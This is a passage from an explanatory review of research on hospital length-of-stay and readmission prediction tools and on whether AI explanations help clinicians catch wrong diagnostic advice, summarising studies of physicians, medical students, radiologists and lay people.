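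Local practice also affects length of stay. None of the three units that Santos and colleagues studied had explicit discharge criteria, and the intensive-care physician and the patient's specialist decided together. Only one of the hospitals had a step-down unit, for patients who no longer need intensive care but are too ill for an ordinary ward. Two patients in the same condition could therefore stay for different lengths of time because they were in different hospitals. Sicker patients usually stay longer, but the most severely ill may die within a day or two, so a short stay can mean either a quick recovery or an early death.

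Clinicians' past decisions also enter the model when developers train it. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much a model can predict from those decisions. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model's only inputs were some details about the patient and the admission, and what the hospital charged for on the first day, such as tests, scans, drugs and the type of bed. The charges showed that a physician had ordered a troponin test, which looks for heart damage, but not the result.

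The model separated stays of 7 days or more from shorter ones with an AUC of 0.82. A published model that used full medical records, including test results, vital signs and clinicians' notes, reached 0.86. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different hospitals, but most of the differences favoured the model with full records. It used 24 hours of data on every patient, while the other model had only half an hour of charges for someone who arrived at 11:30 in the evening. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models of this kind may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders".

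Suppose a physician suspects a clot in a patient's lung and orders a scan, which comes back clear, so she rules out the clot. A model that relies on orders may still predict a long stay, because patients who have that scan tend to stay long. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a case like this and add that the physician, puzzled by the high risk, might depart from her usual care to find out why it is high. To correct the prediction, she needs only the scan result, which she already has.

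For the same reason, agreement between a clinician and the model is less informative than it looks. If the model predicts a long stay because of tests she ordered when she became worried, its prediction reflects her own suspicion and should not make her more certain.

### Physicians and software in three intensive care units

Length of stay is hard to forecast even without these complications. In the study by Santos and colleagues, 65 physicians in São Paulo forecast the stays of 555 intensive-care patients between August and December 2019. Half of the physicians had worked in intensive care for at least 10 years. The researchers compared their forecasts with those of Epimed Monitor Performance, software that estimates a patient's stay from the diagnosis and first-day clinical information.

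The correlation between forecast and actual stay was 0.34 for the physicians and 0.36 for the software, where 1 would be a perfect match in how the two rose and fell. The researchers then fitted a line to each set of forecasts to remove any steady tendency to guess too high or too low. The fitted forecasts still missed by about four days on average, in hospital units where the median stay was three days.

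Sorting the stays into three bands makes the forecasts look better. Physicians and software each chose the right band for about 61% of patients, although forecasting 2 to 5 days for everyone would have been right for 49%. However, the physicians and the software made different mistakes.

| Actual stay | Patients | Physicians chose the right band | Software chose the right band |
|---|---|---|---|
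| Under 2 days | 138 | 26 (19%) | 76 (55%) |
| 2 to 5 days | 271 | 217 (80%) | 189 (70%) |
| Over 5 days | 146 | 95 (65%) | 71 (49%) |
| All | 555 | 338 (61%) | 336 (61%) |

The physicians predicted that only 41 patients would leave within two days, while the software predicted this for 142. When the physicians chose the wrong band, it was usually too long (152 patients, against 65 for whom it was too short). The software more often chose a band that was too short (133 patients, against 86 for whom it was too long). The physicians were clearly better at recognising long stays, which matter most for the unit's costs.

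Since the mistakes differ, a combination of the two forecasts should beat either of them. The reported correlations show by how much. The share of the variation in actual stays that a forecast accounts for is the square of its correlation, so about 12% for the physicians and 13% for the software. For the best weighted combination it is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two correlations with the actual stay and r₁₂ is the correlation between the forecasts, which was 0.46. This gives (0.116 + 0.130 − 0.113) ÷ 0.788, or about 17%. A physician who used the software perfectly would gain a little, and five-sixths of the variation would remain unexplained.

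A real physician would probably gain less, because she would have to know when to trust the software over her own forecast. Santos and colleagues report how often each forecast was right, but not which was right when the two disagreed. They also did not ask physicians to revise their forecasts after seeing the software's, so the study gives no catch rate or spoil rate.

### A recommendation and a patient who wants to go home

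A group led by the economist James Cox avoided part of the problem with length of stay by predicting readmissions instead. Their program, built from the records of 3,202 general surgery patients, estimates each day the chance that a surgical patient will be readmitted within 30 days if discharged that day. It compares the estimate with a target set 10% below the past readmission rate for the same operation, then makes one of three recommendations.

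For an operation with a past readmission rate of 20%, the target is 18%. If a patient's estimated readmission risk is 19% on day 6, the program recommends keeping the patient. If the estimate is 16% on day 7, but the upper end of its 80% confidence interval is 20%, the program leaves the decision to the physician. If the estimate is 13% on day 8 and the upper end is 17%, the program recommends discharge. It therefore recommends discharge only when the risk is fairly certain to be below the target.

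In an experiment that Cox and colleagues published in 2016, physicians who disagreed with the program's recommendation had to opt out of it. Normally a patient stays in the hospital until someone decides to discharge them, but under this default a physician who does nothing follows the program, whatever it recommends. Such a default can raise agreement because it makes physicians look at the recommendation, or because opting out takes effort. Only the first makes them more likely to notice an error, and the rate of agreement can't show which happened.

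Their later experiment tested whether clinicians with the program still listen to the patient. Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, recruited 38 third- and fourth-year medical students and eight people trained to play patients recovering from major abdominal surgery. Each player used the same real patient's medical record throughout, but acted well and eager to go home in some sessions, and unwell and reluctant to leave in others. Every student met four eager and four reluctant patients. On each simulated day, the student read the updated record, examined the patient and decided whether to discharge her. Half of the students also saw the program's recommendation and its estimates of the risk of readmission.

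The average stay was 8.1 days for students with the program and 8.8 days for those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The patient's attitude mattered more, as students kept reluctant patients about two days longer than eager ones.

The students also followed the program more often when the patient agreed with it. When it recommended discharge, students who saw the recommendation discharged eager patients 58% of the time and reluctant patients 38% of the time. Students without the program did so 51% and 25% of the time. The program therefore raised agreement by about 12 percentage points for reluctant patients and 7 for eager ones, although the 7-point increase could be due to chance.

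Cox and colleagues examined what the patients' reports had added by comparing these decisions with those of people who had worked from the same eight records in an earlier experiment without meeting a patient. Among students without the program, an eager patient had 75% higher odds of going home on a given day, and more than five times the odds early in the stay. With the program, the effect of eagerness was too small to distinguish from zero. Reluctance lowered the odds of discharge by 40% without the program and by 67% with it. The program seems to have stopped students from sending eager patients home too soon, while still letting them keep a patient who said she felt ill.

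Cox and colleagues conclude that the students neither ignored the program nor relied on it too much. The first claim is well supported, but the experiment's design makes the second harder to establish. The researchers determined whether a discharged patient came back by a random draw based on the program's own estimate of her risk. The estimate was therefore correct by design, and the patient's report added no information about her chance of readmission. On a real ward, a patient who feels worse than her test results suggest may have a complication that the tests haven't yet picked up. No patient in the experiment had such a complication, so a student who kept her in hospital because of what she said could not have been correcting an error in the estimate.

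The students earned $15 for each patient who stayed out of hospital and nothing for an earlier discharge, so they had a financial reason to be cautious. Readmissions did not clearly differ between the groups. The odds of readmission seemed lower with the program among patients who had high-risk operations, but this result was not statistically significant.

An earlier version of the paper by Cox, Leeds and colleagues, *Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, compares its results with those of an experiment in which participants had no patients to examine. In the experiment without patients, the average stay was 6.6 days with the program and 7.6 without. Decisions matched the program's recommendations 78% of the time for participants who saw them and 63% for those who did not, a gap of 15 points. When students had a patient to talk to, the gap was only 4 points (63% against 59%). The experiment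 without patients included qualified doctors in training as well as students, so the patient may not be the whole reason for the difference. But a smaller gap is what one would expect if people give a recommendation less influence when they have information of their own.

Both groups of participants saw either the whole program or none of it, so the experiments measure the effect of having a recommendation but can't show whether the reasons for it would have made any difference.

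### What an explanation could add

An explanation could help a clinician correct a length-of-stay prediction by showing her which factors the model used. If the list for a pneumonia patient includes "lung scan ordered", and she knows that the scan was clear, she can discount the days it added. If the list doesn't mention arrangements at home, she can add the days the patient will spend waiting for them. In the online experiment by Tong and colleagues, people who knew which features an algorithm used became better at judging when they had something to add.

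*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* tested this with healthcare professionals who forecast how long operations would take, which hospitals need to know to schedule operating theatres. There were four groups of participants. Two groups saw only the model's prediction, and the other two also saw an explanation. Within each pair, one group had the same information as the model, and the other knew things the model did not, as a surgeon often does.

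Participants sensibly trusted the model less when it had less information than they did. Explanations raised their trust whether or not the model was missing information, but did not consistently improve their forecasts.

One possible reason is that a general rise in trust helps when the model's prediction is accurate and does harm when it is wrong. Suppose a model predicts 120 minutes for an operation. The surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue from earlier surgery, which the model doesn't, and correctly expects 180. With a weight of advice of 0.5, she forecasts 150 minutes and is 30 minutes out. If an explanation makes her trust the model more and her weight rises to 0.75, she forecasts 135 and is 45 minutes out. If she had expected 180 minutes for a patient without scar tissue, and the operation had taken 120, the same rise in trust would have cut her error from 30 minutes to 15.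 To help her correct the model, an explanation would need to lower her weight for the patient with scar tissue and raise it for the other, but the experiment reports a rise in trust in both settings.

An operation is over in hours and the surgeon is present throughout, whereas a hospital stay can be prolonged by a wait for a place in a care home. A surgeon also finds out the same day how far off her forecast was, while a physician who estimates a stay on admission may be off duty when the patient leaves. Explanations may therefore not have the same effect on forecasts of operating time and length of stay.

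### Six physicians and a new kind of explanation

Most research on explanations for length-of-stay predictions is about building them. In *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, Guo, Bardhan and colleagues developed a model that estimates whether a patient will leave intensive care within 7 days. They chose a yes-or-no question because the model's forecasts of the number of days were off by more than 5 days on average, which they considered too inaccurate to be useful in a clinic.

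This model's explanation is a diagram in which circles stand for the patient's characteristics and lines for the links between them. A larger circle or thicker line means the model gave that characteristic or link more weight. The diagram shows which pairs of factors mattered together, whereas lists of factors usually treat each one separately.

Guo and colleagues compared the diagram with the explanations of two other models for the same patient, a 46-year-old man in a surgical unit who stayed longer than 7 days. All three models correctly predicted the long stay, but they put his chance of leaving within 7 days at 8.5%, 34.2% and 4.6%. All three explanations highlighted his respiratory illness. Only the new model gave much importance to combinations of factors, and it attributed much of the illness's effect to his age and the drugs he was taking. A physician who saw only one of these explanations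 would have a plausible account of the prediction, but couldn't tell from the screen that another model had reached the same prediction differently.

In a questionnaire, six intensive-care physicians in central Texas rated five statements drawn from the model's explanations on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They generally disagreed with the two statements about patients as a group and rated the three about one patient slightly higher. The statement that linked his age and respiratory illness to his length of stay averaged 3.33, slightly above the neutral score of 3.

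The survey measured whether physicians found some statements medically credible. The physicians made no forecasts and had no wrong predictions to catch, so their answers don't show whether the diagrams would help anyone override the model when they should. Low agreement may not mean the explanation was faulty. A physician who rejects a statement may have spotted a misleading pattern like the asthma rule, which an explanation ought to reveal. Four of the six thought the model could help with staffing and the use of resources, which call for a forecast rather than a treatment decision. Guo and colleagues leave randomised experiments in hospitals to future work.

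*Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure* describes a planned experiment that would get closer to real decisions. Six pairs, each made up of a physician and a nurse, will make discharge decisions about simulated cases based on real records. Each pair will decide on ten cases with a model's output and ten without it, talking through the decisions aloud. Recordings of their conversations could show why clinicians reject a prediction. However, the experiment compares having the model's output with not having it, so it won't isolate the effect of explanations.

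### Seven hospitals in Connecticut

The largest claims for these systems come from hospitals that already use them. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes one that covers seven hospitals with more than 2,400 beds. Every morning it estimates each inpatient's chance of going home within 24 and within 48 hours, and it marks patients whose chances are above a threshold with a green alert. Clinicians can click on a probability to see a chart of the SHAP values behind it.

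Staff at each hospital already entered an expected discharge date for every patient during daily rounds. At all seven hospitals, the model was better than these dates at predicting which patients would leave within 48 hours. At the largest hospital, the AUC was 0.64 for the doctors' dates and 0.83 for the model.

The doctors' dates may not have been serious forecasts, however. The paper follows one patient who arrived on 22 March 2023 and went home on the 28th. Each day from the 24th to the 27th, the record listed that day as the expected discharge date. Staff seem to have updated the date each day the patient stayed, perhaps just to fill in a required field. On the 24th, when the patient's condition had worsened, the model put the chance of discharge within 48 hours at 8.6%. If many of the dates in the record worked like this, the comparison shows that the model beats a placeholder, and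 a physician who carefully considered the patient might do better.

Na and colleagues also calculated the effect of combining doctors' predictions with the green alerts. At the largest hospital, half of the patients whom doctors expected to leave within 48 hours did so, and doctors had anticipated 68% of all discharges in that period. If the hospital had counted only patients named by both the doctor and the green alert, 72% of the expected discharges would have taken place. If it had counted patients named by either, it would have anticipated 88% of all discharges.

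Each gain involves a trade-off. The alerts alone identified about 75% of discharges, so if doctors identified 68% and the two together 88%, they must have overlapped on about 55%. Requiring agreement would make the list of expected discharges more reliable but miss more patients who were about to leave. These figures also come from applying a fixed rule to past records, not from doctors seeing alerts and deciding whether to change their minds.

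The researchers also looked at readmissions, using data from before the models went into daily use. Patients who went home without meeting the conditions for a green alert had 32% higher odds of readmission within 30 days than those who met them. This does not show that their doctors were wrong to discharge them, because these patients may have been sicker and might have come back just as often after another day or two in hospital.

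The best-known result is that length of stay fell by 0.67 days per patient. The researchers compared 15 units that had fully adopted the system with 12 that had not, over the same three months of each year.

| Average stay in days, 15 January to 15 April | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units that adopted the system | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| 12 comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

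Between 2021 and 2023, the average stay rose by 0.22 days in the units with the system and by 0.89 days in the comparison units. Patients in the units with the system therefore stayed longer on average in 2023 than in 2021, but 0.67 days less than they would have if their stays had lengthened as much as those in the comparison units.

The whole result depends on that assumption, and there is little data to check it. Only one year of data predates the system, because five of the 15 units were already trying it in 2022. The network chose which units would adopt it first rather than assigning them at random, and units that were keen to start may have been improving their discharge planning in other ways. Na and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and that a few very long stays could distort the averages. Some physicians in the comparison units also had access to the predictions,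 which would make the estimated effect too small. The projected benefit of $55 million to $72 million a year depends on the same 0.67 figure.

Even if the system did shorten stays by that much, the explanations may have contributed nothing. The units received the predictions, alerts and charts together, along with training from the technical team. At the main hospital, physicians who championed the system had met the developers every week during the pilot. The 0.67 is an estimate of the combined effect, and it can't be broken down by whether staff followed or overrode the alert.

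The paper describes one explanation that changed clinicians' minds. The charts showed that the mortality model gave a lot of weight to variation in the size of a patient's red blood cells, which doctors had not treated as one of their main signs. The researchers found several published studies that supported the link, and the doctors agreed to take it into account. The explanation improved the clinicians' judgement, or at least brought it closer to the model's, but this is not an example of clinicians correcting the model.

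During the pilot, physicians also wrote comments when the model gave a high chance of discharge to a patient who wasn't ready. They noted what was keeping the patient in hospital, and the technical team looked for a way to account for it. Some of the information the team needed was unavailable to the model. The system received its data at about 8 in the morning from an extract made at midnight, so it missed anything that happened overnight. It also had no access to the nurses' and case managers' notes, which record problems such as a care facility that has not yet approved a patient's transfer. A chart of the factors behind a prediction can't show information the model lacks, so for a patient waiting on that approval, it would list reasons he was likely to go home without indicating that anything was missing.

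## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnostic advice?

Researchers can test explanations more cleanly for diagnoses than for length-of-stay predictions, because the right diagnosis doesn't depend on what the clinician decides. They take cases with known diagnoses, attach wrong advice to some of them, and give only some participants an explanation of the advice. Several groups have done this since 2023, and their results conflict.

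One of two rival predictions is that explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice by exposing the bad reasons behind it. Suppose a model reports heart failure in a woman who has pneumonia, and shows her X-ray with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. The colour falls on her pacemaker, because the model has learned that people with pacemakers often have heart failure. Her physician sees that a pacemaker doesn't account for her fever and cough, and rejects the advice.

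The second prediction is that an explanation makes any advice more persuasive. Suppose the program instead writes that the woman's breathlessness, swollen ankles and cloudy lungs all fit heart failure. Each statement is true, although a blood-pressure drug caused the swelling. A physician who was leaning towards pneumonia now has three reasons to change her mind. If explanations usually work this way, they should lower both the catch rate and the spoil rate, because they make right recommendations more convincing as well as wrong ones.

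Under either prediction, explanations can raise average accuracy when most of the advice is right, so researchers can tell the predictions apart only if they report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 vignette study in *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from an ordinary model, and the rest came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations,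 which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps reduced the loss by about a fifth, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

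The experiment was a favourable test of the first prediction, because the models' reasons were bad and the heat maps pointed to them. But a heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the model's output, not what information the model took from it. If the map highlights a rib, the physician has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age from the bone and using age as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

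### Written reasons for medical students

Written reasons take less effort to understand. In the draft paper *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave them to 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and then divided the points again. Students earned more for putting more points on the right diagnosis, and the payment rule made it best to report their honest beliefs. The advice was right in 73.4% of cases.

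The researchers randomly assigned students to four versions of the advice, which gave either a single diagnosis or percentages for several diagnoses, with or without clinical reasons. For example, the reasons given for a diagnosis of appendicitis might be pain in the lower right of the abdomen, a high white cell count and tenderness at a particular point.

Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a student put on the right diagnosis, so a student who gave it 60 points scored 60%. According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. In the main results table, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points with right advice, from 87.4% to 93.7%, and lowered it by 4.9 points with wrong advice, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The paper's reported net gain of about 3 points fits the table but not the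 abstract. Both sets of figures support the second prediction.

The effect was largest on students whose first diagnosis differed from the advice. Students who started with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice had put 79.9% on the right answer at first. They put 35.7% on it after advice without an explanation and 21.3% after advice with one, so most of the drop occurred even without an explanation. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis and then received right advice also moved toward the advice, from 8.4% on the right answer to 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

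To measure how much the students trusted the advice, the researchers compared their answers with the answer that correct reasoning would give:

final belief = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m) ÷ 4)

Here p is the probability the student gave GPT-4o's recommended diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, and m is how often GPT-4o is right. The 4 comes from assuming that GPT-4o's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses. Suppose a student first gives appendicitis 10% and GPT-4o then recommends it. If m is 73%, she should raise her probability to about 55%. If she raises it to 63% instead, she is treating GPT-4o as if it were right about 79% of the time.

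| Accuracy that the students' answers implied | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| When the advice was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues treat every figure above 73% as over-reliance. That is too strict for the first row, because a student who recognises good advice should trust it more than the average. The second row is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because students' trust in bad advice rose by nearly as much as their trust in good advice. If the explanations had helped them recognise bad advice, they would have trusted it less than before.

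The paper also suggests why a language model's explanations might persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong. In an earlier experiment where people explained their answers to financial questions to each other, explanations helped the right answers spread, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate or give fewer details. According to Khanna and colleagues, a language model's explanations are about as rich for wrong answers as for right ones, so people lose that clue.

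Explanations also reduced the benefit of showing uncertainty. When the advice was wrong and came without reasons, students put 18.2% on the right diagnosis if they saw percentages and 10.4% if they saw a single diagnosis. Adding reasons cut these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, although the second drop could be due to chance. A student who sees that GPT-4o gives a diagnosis only 60% is warned that the diagnosis may be wrong, and a fluent argument for it seems to weaken that warning.

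### The break-even point

Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the advice is right. Let a again be the share of advice that is right, g the points gained from an explanation when it is right and h the points lost when it is wrong. Explanations raise average accuracy if

a × g > (1 − a) × h

which is the same as

a > h ÷ (g + h).

With the figures from the abstract, explanations would help on average if the advice were right more than about 52% of the time (h ÷ (g + h) = 4.6 ÷ 8.9). With the figures from the main table, the threshold is about 44%.

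The break-even point varies much more between kinds of student. The researchers grouped the students by how accurate they were before seeing the advice and how sure they were of their answers.

| Students | Points gained, advice right | Points lost, advice wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, confident | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20% |
| Less accurate, unsure | 4.8 | 3.0 | 38% |
| More accurate, confident | 5.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
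| More accurate, unsure | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |

For the able but unsure students, the break-even point is above GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.4%, so explanations made them slightly less accurate on average. The paper lists a small net gain for this group, but its own figures don't support that. The loss of 12.4 points is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 5 points. The pattern still makes sense, because these students often had the right answer and were willing to give it up, while students who started with the wrong answer had little to lose from bad advice.

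In all the groups, explanations lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong, and a better model doesn't remove that loss. Suppose 1,000 cases follow the abstract's figures, with the points treated as shares of correct diagnoses. If the advice is right 73.4% of the time, explanations add about 32 correct diagnoses among the 734 cases with right advice and remove about 12 among the 266 with wrong advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time, they add about 41 and remove about 2. Average accuracy improves, but clinicians catch a smaller share of the wrong advice than they would without explanations. A hospital that shows explanations to help clinicians notice mistakes would get better decisions on average but a weaker check on the advice.

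This calculation extrapolates beyond the experiment, which tested advice at only one level of accuracy. If the model were wrong half the time, students would probably start to distrust it, and its explanations might then persuade them less. If it were 95% accurate, they might follow nearly all its advice even without explanations, so explanations would make little difference. Qualified physicians may also respond differently from students.

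The reasons raised students' average score, but it stayed below what they would have scored by copying the advice. A student who put all 100 points on whatever GPT-4o recommended would have scored 73.4%. Weighting the main table's results by how often the advice was right gives about 68% for students who weren't shown reasons and 71% for students who were.

### Radiologists and three formats of advice

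Radiologists responded differently to different forms of written explanation in a 2026 experiment. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short history and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their answers without a list of options.

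A control group had no help, and the other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. One group got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and the third got one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought"). The researchers did not correct any mistakes in the advice.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
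|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover advice with correct explanations and advice with explanations that contained errors. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis.

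Radiologists were most accurate when GPT-4's advice included step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning group did better than the single-diagnosis group mainly because its advice was right slightly more often and its radiologists were more willing to follow correct advice.

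GPT-4 was wrong in only 5 cases in the first format, 7 in the second and 4 in the third, so a single mistake that is obvious to a specialist could change these rates considerably. The mistakes were also not always about the same patients. Step-by-step reasoning kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and its explanation were correct. It no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

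The radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. This is only an upper limit on their catch rate, because they had to type their own diagnoses, and some of those must also have been wrong.

If step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could check each step, they should have hesitated when a step was wrong. But they followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% when it did not. With the other two formats, an error in the explanation made them less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. The radiologists may have noticed the mistakes and considered them minor, but these figures are not evidence that they checked the steps closely.

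The ranked list was a poor format for catching errors, which is surprising because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist chooses from it and doesn't think of a sixth. This can't be the whole explanation, because in 3 of the 20 cases the right diagnosis was on the list, but not at the top.

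### Skin photographs, physicians and lay people

If explanations work by persuasion, people who know less about the subject should be easier to persuade. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with members of the public in an experiment on skin disease. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

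The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about 10 of each participant's 12 and wrong about 2. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

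| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy, model right | Change in accuracy, model wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the confidence figure alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. By the formula above, its break-even point is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. The model was right 83% of the time, so the written explanation raised average accuracy.

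The written explanations could not have revealed the classifier's real reasons, because a separate language model wrote them afterwards to argue for the verdict it had received. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation described an uneven shape, border and colour, and mismatched halves. The mole did look unusual, so each point seemed plausible to someone without medical training. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely included signs that were absent from the photograph. More often they cited a textbook criterion for melanoma that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

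The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, drawn from 34 skin conditions, without a list to choose from. On their own, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the model's advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Unlike lay people, physicians gained most from seeing only the prediction and its confidence. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, an account of the published version, reports the same result and adds that clinicians resisted the model's errors better than lay people did. Xu and colleagues write that experienced physicians with written explanations benefited whether the model was right or wrong.

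The lay people and physicians did different tasks, so the difference between their results may not show that medical knowledge protects against persuasive explanations. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could take away many right answers, and because they chose between two diagnoses, anyone who followed wrong advice was certain to be wrong. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same photographs.

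When the model was wrong, participants in both groups who saw its diagnosis before making their own did worse than those who made theirs first.

### Ten clinicians, ten different responses

These averages may conceal large differences between individual clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found such differences among nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician, who estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They normally do this by measuring the head, but in the experiment they had to judge by eye, which they had not been trained to do.

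Each participant assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. At the first stage they worked alone, at the second they saw the model's estimate, and at the third they also saw an explanation. The explanation marked regions of the image and showed matching regions from earlier images of fetuses of known age, suggesting, for example, that this fetus looked like one of 30 weeks. Participants' estimates of gestational age were off by 23.5 days on average at the first stage, 15.7 at the second and 14.3 at the third. The last improvement could be due to chance. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice might also explain it.

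Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate when they saw the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days. The other four became less accurate, two of them by more than 4 days. No characteristic recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Afterwards, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved.

One participant, whose estimates got worse by 4.4 days, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Ignoring the model was a mistake, since it was off by only 9.4 days on average when used alone. Neither of the two predictions covers this response. An explanation can make a good recommendation look bad, and so raise the spoil rate. Another participant complained that the heat maps and boxes often seemed unrelated to the test image. The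 model may have used a pattern the eye can't see, or its explanation may have poorly described what it did. In either case, a clinician who judges the model by whether its reasons match her own will sometimes reject right answers.

Nicolson and colleagues also tried to measure whether the participants relied on the model at the right times. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved her estimate towards the model's when the model's was closer to the truth than her first estimate, or did not move it towards the model's when the model's was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants' confidence rose slightly but significantly.

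### Where the results conflict

Heat maps and other visual explanations changed little on average in most of these experiments. They made no clear difference to the hospital clinicians in the JAMA trial or to the ten who estimated fetal age, and the lay participants judging moles did about as well with a heat map as without one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

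Written explanations had larger effects, but results differed on which clinicians benefited. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while primary care physicians did best with no explanation. This may be because the radiologists knew the subject well enough to judge the reasoning, whereas the primary care physicians were looking at skin conditions they usually couldn't name. It may also be because GPT-4 diagnosed more accurately when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning also got better advice. In the skin experiment, the prediction was the same whatever explanation came with it.

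The evidence on expertise conflicts too. The able medical students lost more accuracy than the weaker ones when an explanation argued for a wrong diagnosis, while the physicians judging skin photographs seemed to withstand it. Much of this conflict probably arises because the able students were often right before they saw the advice, while the physicians rarely were and so had few right answers to lose. An experiment on skilled clinicians who are usually right, with many wrong recommendations and randomly assigned written explanations, would test the effect of expertise better than either study.

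The JAMA trial and the experiment on medical students are the hardest results on wrong advice to reconcile. In the JAMA trial, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, and the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the students' 4.6 points. But the clinicians saw heat maps that pointed to a model's bad reason, while the students read arguments for a wrong answer. Both results fit the view that an explanation helps only if it gives the reader grounds to doubt the advice, and even then may help very little.

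### Acceptance is not accuracy

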